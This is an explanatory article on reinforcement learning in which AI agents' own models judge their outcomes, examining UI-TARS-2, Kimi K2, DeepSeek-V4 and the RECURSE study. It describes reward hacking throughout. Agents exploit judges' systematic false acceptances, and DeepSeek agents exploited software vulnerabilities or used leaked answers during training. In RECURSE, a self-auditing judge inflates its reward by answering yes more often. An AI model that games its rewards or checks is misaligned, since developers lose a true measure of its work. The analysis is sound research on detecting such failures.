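# Using an AI agent's own model to judge its outcomes during reinforcement learning: accuracy and cost

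## How a model's verdict on its own run becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in well-scored attempts more likely. A short program can score a game or an arithmetic problem, but nobody has such a program for much of what people want agents to do on a computer, so some developers have the model they are training score its own attempts. ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method for part of the training of UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates websites and desktop software from screenshots.

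Suppose an agent is told to turn off the weekly newsletter for an account on a shopping website. It opens the account menu, finds the notifications page, unticks a box and reports that it has finished. It may still have failed, either because it never scrolled down to a "Save" button or because it unticked the order confirmations instead. The shop's database would show whether it succeeded, but the agent's developer does not run the shop and cannot query it. A person could check some attempts, but not the many thousands that training requires. The developer therefore has a model read the record of each attempt and judge whether it succeeded.

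The *policy* is the model being trained, which chooses the agent's actions. A *trajectory* (or rollout) is the full record of one attempt: the reasoning, the actions and what the website returned after each action. An *outcome reward* is a single score for a whole trajectory, based on whether the agent accomplished the task. If a program computes that score by checking the final state or answer, it is a *rule-based reward*. If a model reads the trajectory and produces the score, that model is an *outcome reward model* (ORM), also called a judge here. A *reference-free* judge has no correct answer to compare with, as is usually the case on the newsletter task.

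Checkers are lacking mostly because someone has to define success for each task and then write code that can get access to the result and inspect it. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) point out that a person can easily see whether an M4 bolt meets its specification, but writing a complete set of design rules for one would take far too long. They describe a similar problem for agents that navigate computer interfaces, where the work of building training environments has held back progress. They hope that recognising a finished task may be easier than finishing it, in which case a model might be a usable judge of work it cannot yet do reliably.

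### Four ways to supply the judge

A developer can use a model as the judge in four ways. They differ in how much the judge shares with the policy and in what changes during training.

The simplest method is to copy the policy before training and use the unchanged copy as the judge. Simonds and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. One copy learned to solve arithmetic puzzles and integrals while the original graded it, and they kept the grader fixed so that the reward signal would stay stable. The judge and policy start as the same network, with the same gaps in knowledge. As the policy trains, the judge's accuracy can change even though its weights don't, because it has to grade trajectories less and less like the ones it would have produced itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, raises this problem for reward models in general, noting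 that an old one may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Its solution was to keep training the reward model on new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

The policy can instead grade with its live weights, so every update to the agent also changes its judge. Practice on a website may make the model a better judge of what happens there, but it may also make the model more lenient, and the average reward would rise in both cases. In *StraTA* (2026), the agent flags its own bad steps. The accuracy of those flags, with GPT-5.5 as an independent check, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. This result is encouraging but limited, because the flags concern single steps and add only a small term to a separate outcome reward.

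One model can also learn both jobs. The developer gives it trajectories to judge as well as tasks to perform, so that judging no longer changes merely as a side effect of acting. ByteDance took UI-TARS-2 some way down this road with annotated data and reinforcement learning aimed specifically at judging. The weights are common to both jobs, and the two can still fall out of step. If the practice trajectories come from an earlier stage of training, the model has learned to catch mistakes that the policy no longer makes and has never seen the new ones. (This arrangement can overlap with the frozen copy, since a developer can train a model for both jobs and then freeze a checkpoint to do the grading.)

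All three of these count as *self-judging* because the outcome reward model is the policy, or a copy or checkpoint of it. A *separate judge* has its own weights, not derived from the policy, and can be much larger. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), for example, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored a 4-billion-parameter one. A fixed separate judge, like a frozen copy, scores a policy that keeps changing, but it doesn't start out identical to that policy. Its errors may still overlap with the policy's. Two Qwen models probably share much of their training data, and even judges from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a result that nine leading models used as judges are worth only about two independent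 votes.

### From a verdict to a push

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, including the tokens that spell out a click or a keystroke. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in an attempt more or less probable. A number called the *advantage* determines the direction and size of that change. It measures how much better or worse the attempt scored than expected, and the two common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

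*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO, in which a learned *value function* predicts the reward from the situation so far. This prediction serves as the baseline. In the simplest form, the advantage is the reward minus the prediction. If the value function predicts 0.4 for the newsletter task and the judge returns 1, the advantage is +0.6 and the agent's actions become more likely. If the judge returns 0, the advantage is −0.4 and they become less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once an action's new probability differs from the old one by more than a set fraction (20% is a typical setting), moving it further in the favoured direction doesn't improve the training objective. One batch of verdicts therefore can't change the policy very much, though hundreds of batches with the same fault can.

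The value function also learns from the judge's verdicts, so it learns to predict whether the judge will accept the run. The judge's accuracy limits how well this predicts actual success.

For a language model, the value function is typically another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a way to do without it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The current policy attempts the same task several times.
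2. The judge scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage.
4. The update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

If the agent tries the newsletter task eight times and the judge accepts two attempts, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted attempt therefore gets an advantage of +1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the agent never pressed "Save" in one of the accepted attempts, that attempt still gets +1.73, and the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as the real success because it uses only the scores. If the judge accepts or rejects all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

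An outcome reward also doesn't distinguish the useful steps in an attempt from the useless ones. In GRPO with one score per attempt, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. When the judge accepts an attempt, training reinforces a pointless detour through the help pages as much as the click that completed the task. Only comparison across many attempts can separate the two.

### What a judge's error rates measure

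A judge that answers yes or no can go wrong in two directions, and it takes two numbers to describe it. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successful trajectories that the judge accepts. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed trajectories that it accepts. Write s for the policy's true success rate. The judge's pass rate, meaning the share of all trajectories it accepts, then has two parts, as Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, sets out:

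pass rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes (TPR = 0.90) and 25% of the failures (FPR = 0.25). The judge then correctly accepts 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of all attempts and wrongly accepts 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%. The pass rate is 51%, which is 11 percentage points above the true success rate, and only 0.36 / 0.51 ≈ 71% of the accepted attempts are successes.

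A developer who watches training usually sees the pass rate and not the true success rate, s, so a rising curve is hard to interpret. Suppose the pass rate climbs from 0.51 to 0.60. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, s has risen from 40% to about 54%. But the pass rate would rise by the same amount if the agent had learned nothing useful and the judge's FPR had risen from 0.25 to 0.40. Only an independent check of the real results can distinguish these cases.

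The 71% in the example is the judge's *precision*: of the runs it accepted, the share that succeeded. *Recall* is the share of successes that it accepted, which is just the TPR under another name. Their harmonic mean is *F1*, a common summary figure for judges. *Discrimination* is TPR minus FPR, 0.65 in the example, and says how much likelier a success is to gain acceptance than a failure. Statisticians know it as Youden's index, J. Precision and F1 depend on how often the agent succeeds, and discrimination does not, as the same judge shows when it grades a weak, a middling and a strong policy:

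| True success rate | Pass rate | Precision | F1 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 29% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 71% | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 94% | 0.92 | 0.65 |

So an F1 score means little without the success rate of the runs it was measured on. A judge that scores well on a strong agent's trajectories can give mostly false rewards early in training, when the agent still fails nine times in ten.

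Rule-based checkers also make errors, but they tend to reject correct answers, whereas language-model judges more often accept wrong ones. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics, with an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also draws this contrast between checkers and model judges, though Gupta and Joshi cite at least one reward model that rejects far too much. For training, it matters more whether the errors follow a pattern than which kind of error is more common.

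### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose first that the judge's errors are random among runs with the same outcome. Any success then has a 90% chance of being accepted and any failure a 25% chance, whatever the run looks like. A success therefore receives an average reward of 0.90 and a failure 0.25. The difference, 0.65, is the judge's discrimination. A perfect judge would have a discrimination of 1.

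Subtracting the average reward does not change the gap between successes and failures. With an average of 0.51, a success gets an expected advantage of +0.39 and a failure gets −0.26, compared with +0.60 and −0.40 under a perfect judge. Both advantages shrink to 65% of their correct size but keep their signs. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, σ, which rescales the gap. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the rescaled gap as J/σ, which is about 1.30 in this example and 2.04 for a perfect judge.

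In their model, the policy therefore improves when J is positive, though more slowly with a noisier judge. It drifts without a consistent direction when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests that the damage from noise can be mild. With random errors injected into the rewards for a coding task, the best average unit-test score was 0.869 when both error rates were 30% and 0.892 when both were 5%, with a single random seed in each case.

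In practice, random errors in the reward can do more than delay learning. Training budgets are finite, so slower learning often means a worse final model. The policy must also succeed occasionally, because the algorithm learns by reinforcing successful attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after experimenters flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.40 and the formula predicts only delay. Still, the policy can't learn to exploit purely random error, because a failed run that was rewarded by chance probably won't be rewarded next time.

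A judge with a consistent fault can have the same summary figures as the random judge. For example, a judge that works from the last screenshots might accept every run in which the agent unticks the right box but never presses "Save", and reject every other kind of failure. It might also reject a tenth of the real successes, because saving on this website sometimes sends the user back to the home page, where the box no longer shows. If 40% of attempts succeed, 15% stop at the unsaved box and 45% fail in other ways, the TPR is 0.90, the FPR is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, the pass rate is 0.51 and the discrimination is 0.65.

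An unsaved run earns 1.00 every time, for an advantage of +0.49 before any rescaling, while a real success earns 0.90 on average, for +0.39. Training therefore pushes towards both, but harder towards the unsaved run. As the other failures disappear, the average reward rises above 0.90. Real successes then score below average, and training pushes them down. By then the judge accepts every remaining failure, so its FPR is 1.00 and its discrimination is −0.10, even if its weights have not changed.

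*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic error. Given the true result, random noise doesn't depend on the task or the output, so its rates stay constant during training. Systematic error does depend on them, and its rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the error. Systematic rejections are often harmless because the agent can learn to avoid them. If the judge wrongly fails every run that uses a keyboard shortcut, for example, the agent learns to use the mouse. Systematic acceptances let the agent earn reward without doing the task, and in the paper's experiments the judge's error rate at the start of training did not predict how badly training would end.

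Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum of three terms: the true reward, a bias that depends on the output, and noise. Only the noise averages out over many attempts. They call it *reward hacking* when training increases the bias while the true reward stalls or falls, so the measured reward rises even though the agent gets no better at the task. This happens only if the policy makes the rewarded mistake often enough for training to reinforce it, as Gupta and Joshi point out, so a fault in the judge that no trajectory triggers does no harm.

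With self-judging, the developer doesn't need a second model, and the judge has the same knowledge of the websites and kinds of task as the agent. But a policy that tends to stop with a required box unticked may also tend to pass that attempt when it judges the trajectory. Its judging errors would then occur on the kinds of attempt it already makes, and those are the errors that training amplifies.

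## UI-TARS-2: judging web tasks that have no answer key

UI-TARS-2 supplied its own reward only where ByteDance had no better way to score an attempt. Its training included browser mini-games, browsing questions and general website tasks. For the games, ByteDance wrote short JavaScript programs that read the score, level or remaining lives from the running game. The browsing questions asked the agent to find a fact by working through web pages from screenshots, without a search API. To create each question, a pipeline started from an entity, such as one with a Wikipedia article, dropped the most revealing facts about it and had a language model reword the others more vaguely. Each question therefore came with its answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o only had to compare the agent's answer with the right one.

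ByteDance used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to identify the main functions of 690 websites and turn them into instructions. It calls these general website tasks GUI-General (GUI stands for graphical user interface). On a used-car site, for example, the instruction might be to list automatic cars under $15,000 with the lowest mileage first. Completing the task leaves the page in a certain state, and ByteDance had neither a program to check that state nor a reference to compare it with, so it had UI-TARS-2 judge these runs.

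These tasks are probably easier to judge than most tasks people would give an agent. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, ByteDance left out sites that require a login, built each task from the functions of a single page, and refined the instructions to make them clear, objective and verifiable. A task like turning off a shop's newsletter would have been excluded because it needs an account.

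### The judge's evidence and its training

The judge receives the full text history of a run and the last five screenshots. ByteDance limits the screenshots to five so that the input fits in the context window, the amount of material the model can process at once. In a run of thirty steps, the judge therefore has only text for most of the steps.

The agent wrote the text history, which presumably consists of its reasoning and commands, since the website responds to each action with a screenshot. A command may record only a click at certain coordinates, which means little without the screenshot. Suppose the agent sets the gearbox filter to "manual" by mistake and writes that the site is now showing automatic cars. If the filter panel is still visible at the end, the judge can catch the error. If the agent has since scrolled far down the listings, the judge may have only the agent's account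 of what it did. Comparison tasks are even harder to judge. Five screenshots can't show the product pages of eight cameras, so to confirm which is lightest, the judge must rely on the agent's report for some of the weights.

This problem may have eased during training. The average number of steps on GUI-General tasks fell as the reward rose, so the last five screenshots would have covered a larger share of each run. ByteDance attributes the drop to the agent having learned how the tasks work and needing less exploration. But an agent might also take fewer steps because it has learned to stop as soon as a run looks finished. ByteDance used length penalties in "certain scenarios", partly to discourage stopping too early, but doesn't say whether GUI-General was one of them.

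ByteDance used annotated data and single-turn reinforcement learning to train UI-TARS-2 as a judge. In single-turn training, the model reads one finished record and gives one verdict. Presumably the model received a reward when its verdict matched the annotation. The report gives neither the number of annotated records nor the judge's accuracy before this training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. A developer who skipped it might get a much worse judge.

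The judge is *generative*, which normally means it writes its verdict as text instead of producing a number from an added output layer. ByteDance describes the reward as a scalar score for task success but doesn't give the scale, so it might have been a plain yes or no, or a graded score that ByteDance converted to yes or no for its accuracy test.

ByteDance also doesn't state whether it froze the judge or let it change with the policy. It writes only that it employed "UI-TARS-2", a name that covers several sets of weights. The finished UI-TARS-2 is a merger of several specialised models, so it can't have judged the runs that produced it. The judge must have been either an earlier checkpoint or the live weights of the model in training. ByteDance describes the judge training as preparation for "downstream multi-turn RL", which fits a frozen checkpoint and a model that kept changing as it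 learned to act equally well. If the judge did keep changing, some of the rise in reward could have come from it becoming more lenient.

### What an F1 of 83.8 can mean

ByteDance checked the judge by comparing its yes-or-no verdicts with human annotations on 300 records of GUI agent runs. The judge's F1 was 83.8 out of 100. ByteDance also reports a "relatively high false positive rate" but gives no figure.

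Very different judges can have this F1. The table shows three made-up ones:

| Judge | Successful runs in the test set | Precision | Recall | FPR | Discrimination | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 0.78 | 0.905 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 83.8 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.90 | 0.784 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 83.8 |
| Accepts everything | 72% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83.8 |

On a balanced set of 300 runs, the lenient judge would accept about 38 of the 150 failures and the strict judge about 13. If the agent succeeds in only 30% of its runs, failures make up about 40% of the runs the lenient judge accepts and 21% of those the strict judge accepts. ByteDance's remark that false positives were "relatively high" suggests that UI-TARS-2 was closer to the lenient judge, but ByteDance doesn't say what it was comparing them with.

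The bottom row matters because ByteDance doesn't give the share of successes among its 300 runs either. If 72% of them had succeeded, a judge that accepted every run would also have scored 83.8. UI-TARS-2 did not accept every run, since that would have produced a constant reward and the GUI-General reward rose during training. But the missing share makes its F1 hard to interpret, and the test set is fairly small. On a balanced set of 300, sampling error alone would be roughly plus or minus four points.

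A single accuracy score isn't well suited to measuring reward hacking, though ByteDance presents this test as a way to "more quantitatively examine" it. If the agent had learned to hack the reward, the judge would accept a larger share of its failures after training than before. To detect that, ByteDance would need human labels for runs from both the start and end of training. The report doesn't identify which version of the agent produced the 300 runs, so they may not include behaviour the agent learned late in training.

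### Credit for the correct steps of a failed run

ByteDance concludes that even this imperfect judge "proved effective in RL training". Its explanation is that a failed run may contain many correct intermediate steps, which still earn reward when the judge wrongly accepts the run. ByteDance believes this benefit outweighs the harm of rewarding the run's mistakes.

Accepting a failed run can still help training if most of the agent's actions were right. Suppose an agent on a used-car site sets the gearbox and price filters correctly but then sorts the cars by price instead of mileage. If the judge accepts the run, the agent becomes more likely to set those filters again, which it also needs to do to complete the task. The effect could matter most early in training, when complete successes are rare and a perfectly accurate judge would accept almost no runs.

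But the same reward also makes the agent more likely to sort by price. Sorting by price occurs only in failed runs, so it earns a reward only through false acceptances. The correct steps also occur in successful runs, so they would earn rewards without false acceptances.

The training settings in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* make the explanation harder to accept. ByteDance used PPO with a technique called generalised advantage estimation, which doesn't spread a verdict evenly over the run. It takes the difference between the final reward and the value function's last prediction and passes it backwards through the run, shrinking it by a factor λ at every token. For the policy, ByteDance set

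λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

where l is the length of the sequence. If l counts all the tokens in a run, the difference has shrunk to about 37% of its size 5% of the way back from the end. It is down to 14% at 10% of the way back and below 1% at a quarter. In a run of ten equally long steps, about 86% of the verdict's direct effect falls on the last step and 12% on the one before it, which leaves 2% for the other eight.

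Those eight steps get nearly all their credit from the value function. If setting the gearbox filter raises the predicted reward from 0.3 to 0.5, that action gets credit for the increase. The value function is trained on many runs, so the verdict on the current run has little effect on this credit.

Now suppose that the prediction stands at 0.6 when the agent sorts by price and reports that it has finished. If the judge rejects the run, the difference is −0.6, and it falls almost entirely on the end of the run, where the mistake is. If the judge accepts, a difference of +0.4 falls in the same place. The false acceptance has rewarded the mistake and done very little for the correct filters. (This reasoning works less well for mistakes near the start of a run, and it needs a reasonably accurate value function. In ByteDance's early experiments, the predictions were often negatively correlated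 with the rewards, so it added a stage that trains the value function in advance.)

A simpler explanation is that the judge was more likely to pass a successful run than a failed one, which is enough for the policy to improve in Rad and colleagues' model of random errors. This explanation doesn't rely on the correct steps in failed runs.

ByteDance could help decide between these explanations by training two copies of the agent on the same tasks, using the judge's verdicts for one and correcting the false acceptances for the other. If false acceptances do more good than harm, the copy that keeps them should end up better. ByteDance made similar comparisons for other parts of its method. For instance, it found that PPO gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO, although on the GUI-General tasks those rewards were the model's own verdicts. It reports no run with a different judge, so no measurement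 supports its claim that false acceptances do more good than harm.

### Evidence that the training worked

The GUI-General reward rose during training, but this alone doesn't establish that the agent improved. ByteDance says the rise correlates with better benchmark results. However, the table it cites gives scores only for finished models, not for checkpoints during training, so readers can't check the correlation.

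ByteDance also inspected rewards by hand and found no "substantial signs of reward hacking". This is some evidence against crude hacking, because an inspector would notice an agent that claims success without touching the page. It would be much harder to notice that an agent habitually leaves out the last filter, and ByteDance doesn't say how many runs it inspected or what it looked for. The accuracy test showed that the judge was also rewarding a fair number of failures, so the inspection suggests at most that the agent had not learned to exploit those errors.

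The variety of the agent's behaviour is a little more evidence against reward hacking. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems often makes a model's output more predictable, but in ByteDance's GUI and game experiments the output frequently became more varied. A policy that had settled on one trick for getting the judge to accept its work would probably have become more predictable. ByteDance suggests that hacking is less of a problem for agents than for models that write general text, possibly because task completion is more concrete and easier to evaluate objectively. That is plausible for GUI-General, where ByteDance chose and worded the tasks with objective evaluation in mind.

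The benchmark results are stronger evidence. ByteDance compared the model after supervised training with the model after reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 369 | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld | Phone apps | 116 | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites | 300 | 83.7% | 88.2% |

OSWorld is the most useful of these benchmarks for checking the reward, because its scripts evaluate the results. An agent that had only learned to make its own judge accept failed runs would not score higher there. Most of the GUI training tasks took place in a browser, so the gains on desktop and phone tasks also suggest that the agent learned fairly general skills. ByteDance doesn't state how it scored the Online-Mind2Web runs.

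The gains are moderate in absolute terms, at about 17 more tasks completed on OSWorld, 10 on AndroidWorld and 13 or 14 on Online-Mind2Web. ByteDance reports one score per model and no spread over repeated runs, so some of the difference could be noise. But all three scores rose, so the training as a whole probably did improve the agent.

It is much less clear that self-judging did. ByteDance considered training one model on every kind of task at once too unstable and expensive. It started from a single supervised model, trained separate copies with reinforcement learning for the different domains, and then took a weighted average of their parameters:

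θ(merged) = α₁θ(browsing) + α₂θ(general) + α₃θ(games) + α₄θ(tools) + …

Here θ is a model's parameters, and the weights α are non-negative and add up to 1. The "tools" copy was trained with a terminal and other software tools as well as the screen. Averaging the parameters can work because models trained from the same starting point often remain compatible, so the blend still performs well.

The scores after reinforcement learning match those that ByteDance lists for UI-TARS-2 as a whole, so they reflect several training runs with different sources of reward. The general-website copy learned from the model's own verdicts, the browsing copy from GPT-4o's comparisons with a reference answer, and the games copy from scripts. Practice on browsing questions also teaches an agent to read screenshots, scroll and click the right thing, so it could account for much of the improvement on Online-Mind2Web,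 and perhaps on the other two benchmarks. ByteDance reports that the merged model performs almost as well as the best specialist in each domain, but it gives neither the weights nor the specialists' separate scores on these benchmarks. The general-website copy's score before merging would have been much better evidence about the self-judge.

The baseline also makes the effect of self-judging hard to measure. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 in repeated cycles. In each one, the latest reinforcement-learning model produced new runs, and a validation function selected the good ones for the next round of supervised training. The scores before reinforcement learning come from the supervised model of the last cycle. If earlier cycles also used self-judging, that model had already learned from agents trained partly by self-judging, and the comparison leaves out this part of the effect. Merging creates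 the opposite risk, of crediting the self-judge with improvements that came from other rewards. The published figures aren't enough to separate these two effects. ByteDance also doesn't identify the validation function. If it used the self-judge here too, the judge's errors could have entered the model through its supervised data as well.

ByteDance's later model cards don't resolve the question. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) covers a general-purpose model that can also operate a computer. Seed1.8 scored 61.9 on OSWorld, far above UI-TARS-2, but its scores on AndroidWorld (70.7) and Online-Mind2Web (85.9) were slightly lower than UI-TARS-2's. The card's discussion of GUI agents doesn't describe the rewards used in training, and the two models differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of a judge. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists GUI agents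 as an area of evaluation, but its tables of agent results include none of these three benchmarks. The UI-TARS-2 scores are therefore best read as a before-and-after comparison from 2025, not as a guide to how well agents can use a computer now.

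## One model trained both to act and to judge: Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 to judge single finished runs, but published no measurements of how the model's judging changed as it learned to act. Learning to act can improve a model's judging or make it too lenient. Moonshot AI, with Kimi K2 in 2025, and DeepSeek, with DeepSeek-V4 in 2026, tried to keep both skills in one model by training it to act and to judge.

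*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that a language model reward itself. As *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method, the model from each round of training scores the data for the next. The rounds used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The judge therefore changes from round to round, unlike the frozen grader of Simonds and colleagues, whose 2025 method is also called RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward).

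These systems also differ in whether anything outside the model corrects it. A training loop is *anchored* if the reward or the judge's training uses a program's checks or people's labels. It is *unanchored* if the reward comes only from the model's own verdicts.

### Kimi K2: a critic that also trains on checkable tasks

Kimi K2 is a general language model that can also use tools. Moonshot scored its mathematics, logic and coding with programs where it could. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it had K2 compare its own answers. On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes this as a self-judging mechanism in which the model acts as its own critic. It works as follows:

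1. Moonshot assembles open-source and in-house preference data, which record which of several answers is better. It uses these in supervised training to give K2 a basic ability to judge.
2. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to the same prompt.
3. K2 then acts as the critic. It compares the answers in pairs against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria, and ranks them.
4. The update makes the better-ranked answers more probable.
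5. K2 also attempts problems with checkable answers. Moonshot uses these new attempts and their checked results to keep updating the critic.

Under the rubric's core criteria, every answer should be clear and relevant, keep up a natural conversation, and stay objective without flattering the user. Moonshot added two rules to prevent reward hacking. An answer may not open by praising the user or the question, and it may not explain why it is a good answer. Annotators wrote further criteria for particular kinds of prompt. Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, and K2 decides how much weight to give the others.

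K2's update rule differs from GRPO but also compares answers within a group. For each answer, training minimises

(r − r̄ − τ log(p_new / p_old))²

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in its group, p_old and p_new are the answer's probabilities before and after the update, and τ is a positive constant that limits how far the probabilities move. If the expression reached zero, the new probability would be the old one multiplied by exp((r − r̄)/τ). An answer's probability rises if its reward is above the group average and falls if it is below.

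Only differences from the average count, so it doesn't matter if the critic becomes equally more generous to every answer. This removes one danger of judging with live weights, which is that a more lenient judge makes the agent look better.

But a ranking doesn't establish whether any of the answers is good enough. If K2 ranked eight runs of the newsletter task from the first section and all eight had failed, the most convincing failure would still rank first, and training would reinforce it. Reinforcing the best of eight is reasonable for poems, but it is a poor way to reward an agent that has to finish a job.

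Moonshot didn't describe using the critic to judge whether agent runs succeeded. It had a language-model judge check simulated tool-use runs against a rubric for each task, and kept only the successful runs for supervised training. For software engineering, it ran real tests. K2 is therefore mainly evidence that a developer can run joint training at scale, and much weaker evidence about whether a model can reliably judge its own success as an agent.

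The updates on checkable tasks tie the critic's judgments to verified results. Suppose K2 attempts a geometry problem eight times and a program marks three answers correct. The critic can then learn to prefer those three attempts. Moonshot hopes that this skill carries over to essays, which it has no program to check. The attempts come from the current policy, so the critic also trains on the mistakes K2 makes now, not just those in an old dataset.

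Some of the skill probably carries over, since noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow from the previous step is useful in an essay as well as in a proof. But many faults in writing never arise in mathematics, such as sounding confident when the question is ambiguous. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubric may favour such answers because it penalises hedging and rewards direct, decisive answers, so K2 may overstate its certainty.

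Updating the critic on mathematics wouldn't stop it from preferring overconfident essays, because a program that checks the final answer gives a hedged correct solution and a confident correct one the same score. The critic could become very accurate on checkable problems and still have this bias. Training amplifies this kind of systematic error, and a test on checkable problems wouldn't reveal it.

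K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena on 17 July 2025, based on more than 3,000 votes by people choosing between anonymous answers. This ranking is useful because it doesn't depend on a language-model judge. But K2 differs from its competitors in data, size and architecture as well as reward, so the ranking doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

### DeepSeek-V4: reinforcement learning on the judging itself

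*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's report on its V4 models, states that the policy acts as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the model's judgments as well as its answers. For tasks that are easier to verify, simple programs or test cases can supply the reward.

For hard-to-verify tasks, developers usually train a *scalar reward model* on a large number of human judgments. This model reads an answer and outputs a number. DeepSeek instead prepared training data with rubrics and used the policy itself as a *generative reward model*, like the one in UI-TARS-2, to evaluate the policy's trajectories. DeepSeek trained the policy jointly on judging and on its ordinary work.

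DeepSeek doesn't explain how it rewarded the model for judging. The reward most likely came from human labels, since DeepSeek mentions "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The simplest method would be to show the model a trajectory and a rubric, sample several evaluations, and reward those that agree with a human label. For a trajectory without a label, the reward could be based only on the model's own judgment. How well human judgment anchors V4's judge therefore depends on how many labels DeepSeek used and how widely they were spread over the tasks, neither of which it reports.

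DeepSeek claims that the scoring is highly robust because the model brings its own reasoning to the evaluation, and that a few annotations are enough because the model can generalise from them. It gives no measurements for either claim. The first is plausible for mistakes that careful reasoning can uncover, such as an arithmetic slip, which a model will probably find if it works through the numbers again. But if the policy misunderstood what the user wanted, the judge may misunderstand it in the same way and reason carefully from that misunderstanding. Needing only a few annotations would help developers, since human labels for long agent runs are slow to collect.

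The final V4 models also learned from the self-judging indirectly. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, using supervised training and then GRPO. It then trained one model to imitate more than ten of these specialists by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student model generates its own trajectories and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

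The model that judges itself is therefore presumably a specialist that is still being trained. If a specialist learned to exploit a fault in its own judging, the student could learn the same habit by imitation, even if it never received a mistaken verdict. The student could also inherit the behaviour without the judging skill, because distillation teaches only what the training prompts elicit.

It isn't clear whether DeepSeek still uses this arrangement. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a standard sequence of supervised training, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, with no new algorithms. Its account of that sequence doesn't mention a generative reward model. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from this stage to larger, more varied and more verifiable training tasks and environments.

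To build a coding task, for example, one agent chooses a starting point in a real project and writes the requirements a solution must meet. Another sets up the environment and the tests. Several more agents attempt the task, and an independent agent inspects their attempts for errors in the task and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also trains the model to create better tasks, using a reward based on the tasks' difficulty and correctness.

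This approach still relies on language models' judgment, but uses it to build a checker that can score many runs. An error in the checker may be easier to find and fix than the same error scattered across thousands of separate verdicts. Checkers don't eliminate reward hacking, though. DeepSeek often saw agents attempt it during training, and some exploited software vulnerabilities or obtained leaked answers from services that mirror software packages.

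### The comparisons that Moonshot and DeepSeek leave out

Neither developer's account of its method includes an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one part and keeps the rest the same. For K2, Moonshot could have measured the value of refreshing the critic by freezing it after supervised training, and the value of the checkable tasks by updating the critic without them. For V4, DeepSeek could have left out the reinforcement learning on judging, or given the same human labels to a separate judge of the same size.

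As with UI-TARS-2, checking whether the agent's judging had kept up would require human labels for runs from both the start and the end of training. Better scores for the finished agent would not be enough.

Several studies compare such arrangements using smaller models and mostly different tasks. Their numbers don't transfer directly to K2 or V4, but the studies test the reasoning behind both designs.

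### A judge that learns from its own audits

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can become a better judge when its own evaluations provide the reward. The model reads an answer and a rubric, explains its reasoning and gives a yes or no for each rule. A copy of the model, the *checker*, then audits that reasoning and scores it from 0 to 4, and this score is the only reward. The checker receives the judge's new weights after every training step, so the two always have the same weights.

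In the first version, reward rose with almost no gain in accuracy, a failure that matters for any model with two roles. The checker also answered yes or no, and the reward was the share of its answers that were yes. Between steps 10 and 100, the average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy on the validation set moved from 0.729 to 0.730. The judge had started to answer yes more often. Because the judge and checker shared weights and an answer format, an update that made "yes" more likely in the judge's verdicts also made it more likely in the checker's.

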